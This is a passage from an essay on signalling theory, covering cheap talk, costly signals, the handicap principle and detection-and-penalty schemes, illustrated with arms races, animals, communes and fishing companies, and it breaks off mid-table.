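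"Dove" doesn't help a normal country recognize a committed armer, since all the committed armers say it as well. It rules out only the narrow band of countries between the normal ones and the committed armers. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, committed armers must sometimes arm against peaceful opponents, because they would never reveal themselves. They give the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935 as an example. Hitler promised to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep the promise, and Britain accepted it because it judged that trusting him was worth the risk.

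The result depends on both countries being able to talk and act. With only one speaker, a fairly tough country can't be rewarded for admitting what it is. Baliga and Morris's "white" and "blue" code works in much the same way. It must also be very likely that the game is a stag hunt, since talk would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma. The countries must also know how common each type is and agree that two "Hawks" mean peace, though the words don't suggest this.

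### Secret handshakes

Costless signals can also matter when nobody reasons their way to an equilibrium, in a population whose members copy whatever earns more. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population stuck in the worse of two stable patterns, and a mutant that gives a costless signal and looks for it in others. The mutant's strategy, which became known as the secret handshake, is to play the better pattern with those who signal and behave like everyone else towards those who don't.

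In Skyrms's stag hunt, suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 3. A few mutants raise a hand when they meet someone, hunt stag if the other also raises a hand, and otherwise hunt hare. They earn 3 from the rest of the population and 4 from each other, so they spread. If a mimic appears that raises its hand but hunts hare, it earns 3 from the mutants, less than the 4 they earn from each other, so it cannot displace them.

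The handshake can also work in Aumann's stag hunt, where the promise is not self-signalling. A mutant that meets another mutant earns 9, while a mimic, which gives the signal but hunts rabbits, earns 8 when it meets a mutant. A mutant that meets a mimic earns nothing, so the mutants come out ahead only if they make up more than 7/8 of those who signal. They will therefore do well with a signal that nobody has used before, but a signal will not help them if most of those who already use it hunt rabbits.

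In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshake works only until mimics appear. In a population of defectors, where everyone earns 1, mutants that send the signal and cooperate only with others who send it earn 3 from each other and start to spread. But a mimic that signals and then defects earns 5 from each mutant it meets. If mutants make up a tenth of the population and mimics are still very rare, the average mutant earns 1.2 and the average mimic 1.4. People copy the mimics until the signal no longer identifies cooperators, and the population goes back to defecting.

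Cooperation can survive this if a new signal is available. Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Brian Skyrms modelled the process in a finite population in 2011 and found that cooperators did better when players had more signals to choose from. Mimics can eventually learn any signal, but cooperation can last longer if cooperators are able to switch to one that mimics have not yet learned.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that random experimentation can help too. They simulated 2,500 players, each of whom could signal or stay silent and then cooperate or defect depending on whether the other had signalled. The eight possible strategies included the mimic's. In each update, a player usually considered copying a neighbour, and was more likely to if the neighbour earned more, but sometimes picked a strategy at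 random. Without these random choices, most populations ended up almost entirely defecting or almost entirely cooperating. Random choices broke up settled groups of defectors and gave clusters of cooperators a chance to form again, and cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Average cooperation was highest when players chose at random in about 1 update in 1,000.

Neighbourhoods seem to matter more than talk in Song and colleagues' simulations. When everyone could interact with everyone else, cooperation failed completely without random choices and barely rose with them. In the main simulations, each player had about four neighbours, so cooperators could gain from being near other cooperators. The dilemma was also fairly mild, since a cooperating player gave up at most about 23% of what the other player gained.

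### Talking to two listeners at once

Mimics succeed by telling each listener what that listener wants to hear, which is harder when several listeners hear the same words. An AI developer that announces restraint, for example, speaks to rivals, investors and governments at once. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a second listener makes a speaker more honest and when it makes the speaker less honest.

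One of their examples is a firm that knows whether its finances are strong or weak. It always wants bond-rating agencies to think its finances are strong, and its union to think they are weak so that wage demands stay low. Neither audience can believe what the firm tells it in private. Suppose the firm's gains from telling the truth rather than lying are as follows.

| Listener | Firm is strong | Firm is weak |
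|---|---|---|
| Bond raters | 3 | −2 |
| Union | −2 | 3 |
| Both, in public | 1 | 1 |

In private, a strong firm would tell the union it is weak, and a weak firm would tell the raters it is strong. In public, the firm would lose more from either lie with one audience than it would gain with the other, so it tells the truth and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately will also be honest with both together, because the gains from honesty with each listener add up to an overall gain.

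A second listener can also make an honest speaker lie. Heads of state might be frank with each other in private but posture when voters are listening. The writer of a reference may be less honest if the candidate will read it. The effect depends on which audience the speaker has more at stake with. A firm that wants to scare off a competitor will exaggerate to it in private. If investors are also listening and the firm needs them more, the competitor can learn something from what it says. If the firm cares more about the competitor, the investors can no longer trust it either.

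McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that public talk can be even less informative when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. The speaker may then be able to inform each listener in private but unable to say anything credible in public.

A promise is harder to make honest in this way than a report about finances. Suppose a fishing company's lenders hear it promise its rival to stay off the spawning ground, and they charge it more if they expect a small catch. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a conditional cooperator gains 2 from being believed, because both companies then stay off and earn 3 instead of 1. An exploiter gains 4, because it earns 5 instead of 1. If the lenders' reaction costs both types the same, any reaction strong enough to deter exploiters from promising will also deter conditional cooperators, who have less to gain. The lenders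 make the promise more honest only if exploiters depend on them much more heavily than conditional cooperators do.

Speakers may also prefer to say nothing, even when everyone would believe them. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both employees think their chances are about even, both may stay with the firm. If the boss tells them the truth, one will leave, so a boss who wants to keep both does better by saying nothing.

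### When nobody knows how far interests overlap

Overlapping interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it, because there is still a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Crawford points out that the standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling, because they distinguish between messages by their direct effect on payoffs, and cheap-talk messages have no such effect.

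There are nevertheless reasons to expect the more informative outcome. Wolitzky describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which an equilibrium passes if a fleet that had found no fish would not want to prove it, even if it could. The fleet's ideal quota would be 1/20, and proof would bring a quota of 0. If the council ignores all reports, the quota is 1/2, so the fleet would much rather offer proof. With two intervals, the lowest report brings a quota of 1/5, and the fleet would still prefer to offer proof. With three, the lowest report brings 1/15, which is closer to 1/20 than 0 is, so the fleet would not want to offer proof, and only this equilibrium, the most informative one, passes the test.

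Chen, Kartik and Sobel also show why an equilibrium might be expected to pass this test. It does so if fleets dislike lying even very slightly, or if there is a small chance that the fleet is simply honest and the council simply believes it, provided that a larger stock never leads to a lower report and a higher report never leads to a lower quota. This is encouraging for reports of fact, but the arms race has no equally clear answer. In one equilibrium, countries ignore all messages and always arm. Baliga and Sjöström find a further informative equilibrium, in which the countries keep the peace only about half the time even when committed armers are extremely rare.

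A more serious difficulty is that the listener may not know how far the speaker's interests overlap with its own. The council could interpret the fleet's reports because it knew that *b* was 1/20. Suppose half of all fleets have a bias of 1/2, and the council cannot tell which. If fleets keep using the three reports, those with the large bias will say "high" unless they have found almost no fish. The average stock behind a "high" report then falls from 0.73 to 0.59. The council should therefore trust the report less, which leaves the less biased fleets worse off. They cannot fix this by announcing that their bias is small, since a fleet with a large bias would say the same.

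The outcome of the arms race depends heavily on how common committed armers are. If the advantage of arming alone were about 2.9 instead of 0.18, nearly 3 countries in 100 would be committed armers. In the better of the two informative equilibria, the chance that neither country armed would then fall from 81% to 50%, and the chance that only one did would double to 28%. If more than about 8 countries in 100 were committed armers, no equilibrium of this form would exist. Countries can't find out how many committed armers there are by asking, because committed armers claim to be doves.

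## The view that honesty has to be paid for: costly signals and the handicap principle

In an arms race, committed armers call themselves doves because saying so costs nothing. If countries had to prove themselves by a costly act instead, only peaceful countries would perform it, provided that it cost them less than they would gain from their rival's belief and cost committed armers more than they could gain by passing for doves. In general, a costly signal separates two types when only one of them would gain more from being believed than the signal costs it. The economist Michael Spence worked this out for job seekers, and the zoologist Amotz Zahavi soon proposed something similar for animals.

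### A degree that teaches nothing

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones until some time after hiring them. An able worker produces 2 and a less able worker 1, and the employer pays each applicant what it expects that applicant to produce. Applicants can buy education before they are hired. Education adds nothing to what they produce in the model, but *y* units cost a less able worker *y*, in money, time and tedium, and an able worker only *y*/2.

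Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units of education is able and that everyone else is not. Applicants then have no reason to get any amount except 0 or *y*\*. A less able worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so skips it if *y*\* is more than 1. An able worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\*/2 with it, and so gets it if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer's later experience with its workers confirms its initial belief. With a requirement of 1.5, applicants end up with the following:

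| | No education | 1.5 units of education |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able worker** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Able worker** | 1 | 1.25 |

Both groups gain 1 in wages if the employer thinks they are able, so the signal works only because education costs able workers less. If it cost everyone *y*, both groups would make the same choice, and Spence concludes that education could then never be informative, however expensive it was. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. If workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit might not deter less able workers, because it would cost them no more than they gained, and three units would cost able workers 1.5, which is more than the 1 they would gain.

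A costly signal may also give the employer no information. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is not able. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, so the employer cannot tell them apart and pays them all 1.5. They would have earned the same if nobody had studied and the employer had expected nobody to.

Even when education separates the able from the less able, both groups may be worse off than they would be without signalling. If the groups are equal in size and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the less able earn 1, and the able net less than 1.5 after the cost of their education. But if only one able worker skipped education, the employer would take that worker for a less able one and pay only 1. Able workers can be better off with signalling than without it only if they are a minority.

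Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely for a reputation for truthfulness to be worth building. The cost of the signal discourages them from misrepresenting themselves, as concern for their reputation would if they expected to return.

### Peacocks, kittiwakes and Grafen's proof

Darwin explained the peacock's tail by the preferences of peahens, but could not explain why they have those preferences. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that a peahen gains by preferring the tail because it is a burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. Brilliant plumes attract predators, and long ones make it harder to escape. A male that has survived with them has passed a test that many weaker males would have failed, so a peahen that chooses long plumes gets a strong mate. An equally strong male without the plumes would be better still, but she could not pick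 him out.

The handicap principle was poorly received at first. John Maynard Smith struggled with Zahavi's verbal account of leaping antelopes, as he described in a Web of Stories interview. In 1976 he objected that females who chose handicapped males would have handicapped sons. Some early models also assumed that whether a male carried the handicap did not depend on his condition. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, agreed that displays would not spread under that assumption. He instead let each male adjust his display to his own quality, which females cannot see.

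Grafen's model needs three conditions. Display must lower a male's fitness, being judged better by females must raise it, and the fitness lost to a little more display, relative to the fitness gained from a better judgment, must be smaller for better males. He proved that under these conditions there is a stable outcome in which better males display more and females judge every male correctly. In a second version, males' handicaps also harm their mates, as Maynard Smith had objected they would. Males then display less, but the display is still honest.

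Grafen also proved a converse, that if a stable display rises with quality, and males gain when females think better of them, the display must be honest, costly and costlier for worse males. His argument is roughly that females who misread the display would do better with a different reading, so in a stable outcome they read it correctly. A male could therefore pass for a slightly better one by displaying a little more. If he doesn't, the extra display must cost him more than he would gain from it. The slightly better male does display that much, so it must cost him less.

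In one of Grafen's examples, a male of quality *q* who displays at level *a* survives with probability *q* to the power *a*, where *a* is at least 1. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of survival by a fifth for a male of quality 0.8, from 0.8 to 0.64, but by four fifths for a male of quality 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.04. Suppose that 0.2 is the lowest quality and that the number of a male's mates grows with the cube of the quality females see in him. In equilibrium, the worst male displays as little as he can and survives with probability 0.2. The male of quality 0.8 displays so much that his chance falls to about 0.21, and a male of quality 0.5 has a chance of only about 0.09. Better males still leave more offspring, because they have more mates. But a biologist would learn little about whether the display was a handicap by checking whether the showiest males died youngest.

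Kittiwakes, which are cliff-nesting gulls, provide some field evidence. They fight ferociously for sites in the centre of the colony while many well-protected sites elsewhere stay empty. According to Zahavi, J. C. Coulson found in 1968 that birds at the centre bred more successfully than those at the edge. Safety could explain why black-headed gulls fight over central nests, which are safer in their colonies, but kittiwakes on their cliffs have little to fear from predators. Zahavi suggested that a central site shows females that its owner could withstand the fight.

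Coulson's findings fit this suggestion, but they do not show that a weak bird loses more than a strong one from the same fight, or that females choose mates by their sites. The central sites might also have helped their owners to breed. Zahavi offered all his cases as illustrations, not proof. Grafen's mathematics did more to persuade biologists, although Penn and Számadó (2019) maintain in *The Handicap Principle* that the principle is wrong.

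Honesty in Grafen's sense allows some cheating. Predators avoid brightly coloured prey because most of it tastes bad, and this also protects a few edible species that are brightly coloured. Grafen compares such cheats to a tax on the signal's meaning. If the cheats became common enough, predators would start eating bright prey and the signal would stop working.

Waste is also unnecessary when the two sides want the same thing. Grafen gives the example of worker bees in a hive whose single queen has mated only once. The workers have no conflict of interest, so he expects their signals about food or the hive's temperature to be clear and cheap.

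### Why burning money fails in a single encounter

A worker's ability or a male animal's strength exists before the signal is sent, and it plausibly makes the signal easier to send. A promise to cooperate, however, is about what the speaker will do next, and intending to cheat doesn't make wasting money any more painful.

Suppose a fishing company can publicly burn a sum *c* before the one night on which it and its rival might fish the spawning ground. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rival's trust is worth *R* − *P* = 2 to a conditional cooperator and *T* − *P* = 4 to an exploiter. To separate the two types, *c* would have to be less than 2, so that the cooperator would burn it, and more than 4, so that the exploiter would not. No sum meets both conditions, and changing the payoffs doesn't help. *T* is greater than *R* in every prisoner's dilemma, so the exploiter always gains more from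 trust, while burning the money costs both types the same.

With these payoffs, burning money cannot even shift the rival's belief part of the way towards trust.

1. Suppose that burning *c* raises the chance that the rival cooperates from *h* to *h*′.
2. An exploiter defects in any case, and the rival's cooperation is worth 4 to it. It gains 4(*h*′ − *h*) from the fire.
3. The rival's cooperation is worth 3 to a conditional cooperator that cooperates, and 1 to one that defects, if it values cheating a cooperator at 2 as before. It therefore gains at most 3(*h*′ − *h*).
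4. If the fire is worth *c* to any conditional cooperator, it is worth more than *c* to every exploiter, and they all burn the money.

Thus, if conditional cooperators ever burn money, exploiters always do. A conditional cooperator is never more likely than an exploiter to burn money, so seeing it burned never raises the rival's belief that it is dealing with a conditional cooperator. If some conditional cooperators keep their money, seeing it burned lowers that belief.

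### An opening gift

Repeating the game can reverse which type gains more from trust. Suppose the companies now fish the lake every night, and each learns in the morning what the other did. If either betrays the other, trust ends and both fish the spawning ground from then on. The companies care only about money, but some are more patient than others. A patient company values a payoff tomorrow at 0.8 of the same payoff today, and an impatient one at 0.3. These fractions are their discount factors, δ.

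A company earns 1 every night without trust. If it is trusted and keeps cooperating, it earns an extra 2 every night, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). If it exploits its rival on the first night, it earns an extra 4 that night and nothing extra afterwards.

| | Gain from lasting cooperation | Gain from exploiting once |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient company (δ = 0.8)** | 10 | 4 |
| **Impatient company (δ = 0.3)** | 2.9 | 4 |

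A patient company will cooperate if its rival trusts it, which makes that trust worth 10 to the company. An impatient company will exploit the trust at once, which makes it worth only 4. If the rival trusts only companies that open with a gift, and the gift costs the giver between 4 and 10, patient companies will give it and impatient ones will not. The gift costs both types the same amount, so it separates them only because they gain different amounts from being trusted. In Spence's market, both groups stood to gain the same amount, but the signal's cost differed between them.

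The gift should cost only a little more than 4. Every company with a discount factor above 1/2 would keep its promise, but if the gift cost 6, those with factors between 1/2 and 2/3 would not find it worth giving. The scheme also depends on both types minding the gift equally. A rich exploiter that minds a gift of 6 no more than other companies mind a gift of 3 will give it and then fish.

A patient rival often does better to trust strangers without requiring a gift. If the stranger is impatient, the rival loses 1 on the first night and then stops trusting it. If the stranger is patient, the rival gains 10. Trusting without a gift is therefore better as long as more than 1 in 11 strangers are patient. In that case, a custom of giving gifts at the start would make each patient company give up more than 4 to spare its rival the risk of losing 1. The gift becomes useful when patient companies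 are rarer than that, or when a single betrayal does much more damage.

*Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols* (Camerer, 1988) formally models gifts as signals of how much a person intends to invest in a relationship. Economists had wondered why people consider it crass to give cash, or exactly what the other person asked for, even though such gifts waste the least. Camerer argued that an inefficient gift can be a better signal.

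Carmichael and MacLeod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from an evolutionary model. In their model, partners who customarily exchange gifts when they first meet can come to trust each other and cooperate, and the gifts may have little practical value.

The fishing companies show how a gift's uselessness can help. Suppose a company can betray one rival and move the next day to another lake, where nobody knows it. Losing a rival's trust no longer deters it, since it can earn 5 a night by moving on, while a faithful company earns 3. Now suppose companies exchange gifts whenever they meet a new partner. Each gift costs the giver *c* and is worth *v* to the receiver. A company that moves every night loses *c* − *v* every night, while a faithful one loses it only once. For a company with a discount factor of 0.8, staying faithful is at least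 as profitable as moving on if *c* − *v* is at least 2.5. If the gifts are cash, *v* equals *c*, so the exchange has no net cost and moving on is still more profitable.

### When the cooperative act is the signal

In all these models the sender first wastes something and then cooperates. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, asked whether cooperating could itself be the signal. They imagined a group of 10 to 100 people in which any member can benefit all the others at some loss to themselves, for instance by sharing out a large catch. Nobody repays the favour, so without some other reward nobody would do it.

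The reward in their model comes from alliances. Some members are of high quality, such as strong hunters, and can provide the feast at a cost *c*. For the others it costs more, *c*′. Each member then looks for an ally, prefers a strong one, and cannot observe strength directly. A member gains *s* from each person who chooses him. If a fraction *p* of the group is strong and only the strong give feasts, everyone chooses among them, and each attracts about 1/*p* allies. Honest signalling is then stable if

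*c*′ > *s*/*p* > *c*.

Suppose that 5 people in a group of 20 are strong, that *s* is 1, and that a feast costs a strong member 2 and a weak one 6. Each giver attracts about four allies, which is enough to make a feast worthwhile only for the strong. If 12 of the 20 were strong, each giver would attract fewer than two allies, and even the strong would lose by giving a feast. If only 2 were strong, a weak member could recover his 6 by giving a feast too. The same feast, at the same cost, can therefore be an honest signal in one group and not in another.

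Honest signalling does not require the strong to bear a cost. The condition can hold when *c* is zero, or even when the strong enjoy giving the feast, because *c*′ deters the weak. The anthropologist Lee Cronk argues more generally that some honest signals are not costly, and that some of the costs signallers bear do nothing to keep them honest.

Gintis and colleagues found that giving no feasts is also a stable outcome, as long as a randomly chosen ally is better than none. A group might still start giving feasts by chance, or because its strong members benefit directly from the feast, or because the custom began among relatives.

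The condition also does not require the signal to help anyone. A man could show his strength by bullying or brawling, and in some competitive potlatches among the Kwakiutl, people destroyed surplus goods. Gintis and colleagues think that generous signals will often prevail over harmful ones. A feast draws a larger audience, people may prefer allies who have already benefited them, and someone who is generous to the group may also be generous to an ally.

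That last link matters most for promises, because a feast proves that a hunter is strong but not that he will keep his word. Gintis and colleagues assume the link and offer plausible examples. One resembles the opening gift. Sharing may show that the giver can honour commitments, if sharing was worthwhile for him only because he meant to continue the alliance.

The paper by Gintis and colleagues is theoretical, and the chimpanzee observations they cite are inconclusive. Male chimpanzees hunt in groups and share the meat. Craig Stanford and colleagues found that the number of fertile females present was the best predictor of how often the males hunted, and suggested that they traded meat for sex. John Mitani and David Watts studied another population, where only the number of adult males was a good predictor, and suggested that males traded meat for one another's support. Gintis and colleagues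 point out that both findings would also make sense if the hunters were showing off to an audience.

### Costly rules and the survival of communes

Members of a commune share what they produce, so each gains by leaving the work to others. Many religious communities also impose burdens that produce nothing, such as fasts or long services. *Why aren’t we all hutterites?* (2003) develops William Irons's theory that such rituals are hard-to-fake signs of commitment. Someone who believes and means to stay presumably finds daily prayer easier to bear than someone who came for the free meals. If so, a demanding commune will put off shirkers, and its members will have more reason to trust one another.

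Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this theory on 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. They used historical sources to record the constraints and rituals that each commune required of its members, and compared these with how long the commune lasted. They treated survival as a measure of cooperation, because a commune whose members will not work together is unlikely to last. Religious communes that demanded more of their members survived longer, as the theory predicts, but secular communes showed no such relationship.

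The result for secular communes makes it hard to argue that cost alone was responsible, since giving up meat or tobacco is a sacrifice in a socialist commune too. Spence's model suggests that a secular rule may have been about as hard on committed members as on shirkers, so following it would not have shown who was committed. Alternatively, something else about religious communes might have made strict rules useful to them.

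The rules may also have changed people instead of sorting them. A member who has given up outside friends and property has less to go back to, and may work harder as a result. Henrich, an anthropologist, suggests that costly displays help to spread belief, because people who watch others make sacrifices for a creed are more likely to adopt it. Either process could keep a strict commune together even if its rules deterred no shirkers. Causation could also run the other way, since a commune that lasted for decades had more time to add rules. Sosis and Bressler could not assign rules to communes at random, so we cannot tell from their correlation which of these explanations is right.

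Size and land ownership may matter more than religion. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, point out that earlier claims about religion and commune survival mostly came from comparisons that did not control for other differences. They used data collected by the Fellowship for Intentional Community to track the survival of 454 modern American communes from 1995. Once they controlled for other factors, religion had no significant direct effect. Survival depended on the commune's population, land ownership and age. They tested the effect of religion, not of burdensome rules, so strictness may still have helped the religious communes of the nineteenth century. But if the stricter communes were also larger, or more often owned their land, those differences could explain why they lasted.

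## The view that the price of breaking a promise matters, not the price of making it

A strict commune imposes the same fasts on loyal members as on shirkers. If it could find the shirkers and fine them, it would not need the fasts. Loyal members would then give up nothing, and a newcomer's promise to work would still be believable, because the fine would exceed the gain from shirking. On this view, a signal is honest when sending it falsely costs too much, even if sending it truthfully costs nothing. The argument developed in biology as a criticism of the handicap principle, and it applies directly to promises.

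### Honest signals that cost nothing

Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, studied the simplest game in which one animal can signal to another. In the courtship version, a male of high or low quality either grows long tail feathers or does not. A female sees the tail but not the quality, and accepts or rejects him. She gains only by accepting a high-quality male, whereas every male gains *V* if she accepts him. Long feathers cost a high-quality male *c* and a low-quality male *c*′. If females accept only long-tailed males, high-quality males will grow long tails and low-quality males will not, provided that

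*c*′ > *V* > *c*.

The condition for an honest feast in the model by Gintis and colleagues has the same form. Suppose that *V* is 4 and *c*′ is 5. A long tail is then an honest signal whether it costs a high-quality male 3 or nothing. It is honest even if he gains 2 from it, as he might if he catches insects in flight and long feathers help him to fly. Hurd calls this an anti-handicap. The cost *c*′ deters low-quality males from cheating, and they incur it only if they cheat. If *c*′ were only 3.5, they would grow long tails too, and the signal would fail whatever it cost high-quality males.

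Hurd doubted that cost-free signals would occur where quality and display vary by degrees, as they do in Grafen's model. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that they can. In their simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its own at no cost, but dies if it claims more. Every animal then claims exactly its own quality, at no cost.

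The cost does not have to be so drastic. Suppose a sender gains 1 for every unit of quality that receivers believe it has. Honesty is its best choice only if exaggerating very slightly costs as much as it gains, which is 1 per unit. This determines how steeply the cost rises at the honest claim, but not how high it is there. For example, let a sender that exaggerates by *x* pay

*k*(*x* + 1/(2*k*))²,

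and let it pay nothing if it understates its quality by more than 1/(2*k*). The slope at *x* = 0 is 1 whatever *k* is, and an honest sender pays 1/(4*k*). If *k* is 2.5, honesty costs 0.1. If *k* is 25, the cost rises much more sharply and honesty costs only 0.01. Exaggerating by 0.1 would then gain the sender 0.1 and add 0.35 to its costs.

Lachmann and colleagues predict cheap signals where the two sides' interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. They compare the elaborate tails of peacocks with the black bibs of male sparrows, which indicate how well the birds fight and cost very little to grow. A sparrow that doubts another's bib can start a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen cannot test a male's genes this way. She can learn their quality only from his offspring, much later, when she can no longer punish him.

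They admit that the sparrow example is somewhat contentious. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, describes a similar case in a species of paper wasp whose facial markings indicate fighting ability. The markings probably take almost no resources to produce, but other wasps are much more aggressive towards weak wasps that have the markings of strong ones.

Punishment by listeners is especially useful for language, where a word costs about the same to say whether it is true or false. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food by naming "goat", "rabbit" or "apple" and then "one", "two" or "three". If saying "two" cost enough to stop him from asking for a second goat he did not need, it would cost too much to use for apples. Listeners can avoid this problem by punishing a false sentence as a whole. They can also punish only the falsehoods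 that harm them. Someone who buys a car that does 20 miles per gallon will be angry with a dealer who claimed 30, but not with one who claimed 10.

### What this leaves of the handicap principle

Grafen proved that, under his assumptions, an honest display must be costly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, identify the assumptions that lead to this result. Grafen's model and others like it assume that a stronger signal always costs more, and that the worst senders do not signal and incur no cost. It follows that any sender that does signal must incur some cost. These assumptions may be realistic for many animals, but honesty does not require them.

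Számadó and colleagues derive a general formula for the costs that can support honest signalling. One part of the cost depends only on the sender's quality. In models where costs and benefits are added together, this part is the same whatever the sender signals, so it cannot affect the choice of signal and can be positive, zero or negative. Honesty depends on how the rest of the cost changes when the sender departs from the honest signal. In Grafen's model, survival and mating success are multiplied instead, so the parts of the formula are not fully independent, but honest signals can still have no cost or even benefit the sender.

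In Grafen's example, a male of quality 0.8 loses nearly three quarters of his chance of survival by displaying. But Lachmann and colleagues constructed costs for a similar game under which no honest male loses more than about 1% of his fitness by displaying.

Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's model supports a different hypothesis, which Zahavi proposed in 1977, that each male adjusts his display to the cost he can bear. Under this hypothesis, selection favours displays despite their cost and keeps that cost as low as possible, whereas under the handicap principle signals evolve because they are wasteful. Penn and Számadó find no evidence that any signal is honest because it is wasteful.

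The peacock itself may not fit the principle. Számadó and colleagues cite a study in which males with longer trains took off faster than others. The train could still be a burden, since males with longer trains may simply be stronger. Measuring the burden on honest senders therefore reveals very little about what keeps a signal honest. To find that out, researchers would have to alter the signal and measure the effect on the same kind of animal, as Lachmann and colleagues recommend.

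Chisausky and colleagues defend a more modest version of the idea. One of them, Carl Bergstrom, also co-wrote the 2001 critique. They accept that free signals refute the handicap principle as a general law, but maintain that the handicap hypothesis is still logically valid. According to that hypothesis, some costly signals stay honest because they cost dishonest senders more. Chisausky and colleagues argue that costly and free signals work the same way and differ only in how abruptly the cost rises near the honest signal.

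Both sides therefore agree that honesty depends on what a cheat would lose. They disagree about whether to call an honest signal a handicap when it happens to be costly, and about how useful the older theory still is. Some honest signals probably have to be costly. Predators can hear a well-fed nestling's calls as easily as a hungry one's, so begging may be equally dangerous for both. Begging can still be honest because a hungry chick gains more from the food, but the hungry chick has to take the risk. The opening gift between fishing companies works in the same way.

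### Detection and penalties

A promise need not impose that cost on an honest speaker. Suppose a fishing company has promised to stay off the spawning ground, and it expects its rival to stay off too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 3 by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it. Let *q* now be the probability that a patrol catches a company that breaks its promise, and *L* the penalty the company then pays. Keeping the promise is at least as profitable as breaking it if 3 ≥ 5 − *qL*, or

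*qL* ≥ 2.

The penalty must be at least 8 if the patrol catches one cheat in four, but only 4 if it catches half of them. Detection and penalty are substitutes, so halving one requires doubling the other. An honest company pays nothing in either case. These penalties are also large enough if the rival fishes, because breaking the promise then gains the company only 1.

Burning money failed in a single encounter because it could not distinguish conditional cooperators from exploiters, but a penalty can work without distinguishing them. An exploiter facing an expected penalty of 3 will still promise, because a promise that its rival believes brings it 3 instead of 1. It will then keep the promise, because breaking it would bring only 2. The rival learns nothing about the company's type from the promise but can still rely on it. An exploiter that meant to cheat would prefer not to promise only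 if the expected penalty were above 4.

Mistakes make honesty expensive again. Suppose the patrol also fines 5% of companies that kept their promises, perhaps because it confuses their boats with someone else's. Write *f* for this probability. An honest company now expects 3 − *fL*, so the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*)*L* ≥ 2.

With *q* at 1/4, the penalty must rise from 8 to 10, and an honest company loses 0.5 on average.

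| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty needed without mistakes | Penalty needed with 5% mistakes | Average cost of honesty with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 40 | 2 |

When the patrol makes mistakes, a heavy penalty can't fully make up for poor detection. If the patrol catches only one cheat in ten, the necessary penalty costs honest companies 2 on average, leaving them with 1, the same as they would have earned with no agreement. With these payoffs, companies gain from such an agreement only if the patrol is more than twice as likely to fine a cheat as to fine an honest company. If it fines both equally often, no penalty works. Lachmann and colleagues make the same point about sparrows, which would often fight for no reason if they commonly misread each other's bibs.

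### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists have studied similar questions about threats. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back whether or not it fights, or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a cost only if another state challenges it and it backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it later does. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms, which a fishing company could use as follows.

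| | Cost is the same whatever the company does later | Cost depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost: burns money | Reducible cost: refits its boats for deep water, which pays off only if it fishes there |
| **Pays later** | Instalment cost: commits itself to yearly gifts to a hospital | Tied hands: owes a fine if it fishes the spawning ground |

Many real signals combine several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one base in a NATO country at about $260 million a year. A state can also pay in advance for preparations that it would need if it fought. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This reduced what the United States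 stood to lose by fighting, and so made its threat more credible, without improving its chances of winning.

A cost affects whether the fishing company keeps its promise only if the cost depends on what the company does later. If the company burns 3, it ends up with 0 if it stays off the spawning ground and 2 if it fishes there, so fishing still pays 2 more. If it spends 3 on a refit that it recovers only by staying off, it earns 3 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it. A fully recoverable cost has the same effect as a penalty that a cheat is certain to pay.

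Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in 2017. Each read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The description gave the cost of X's signal as 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. In the tied-hands version, X would incur that cost only if it did not follow through. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Their average ratings were as follows.

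| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
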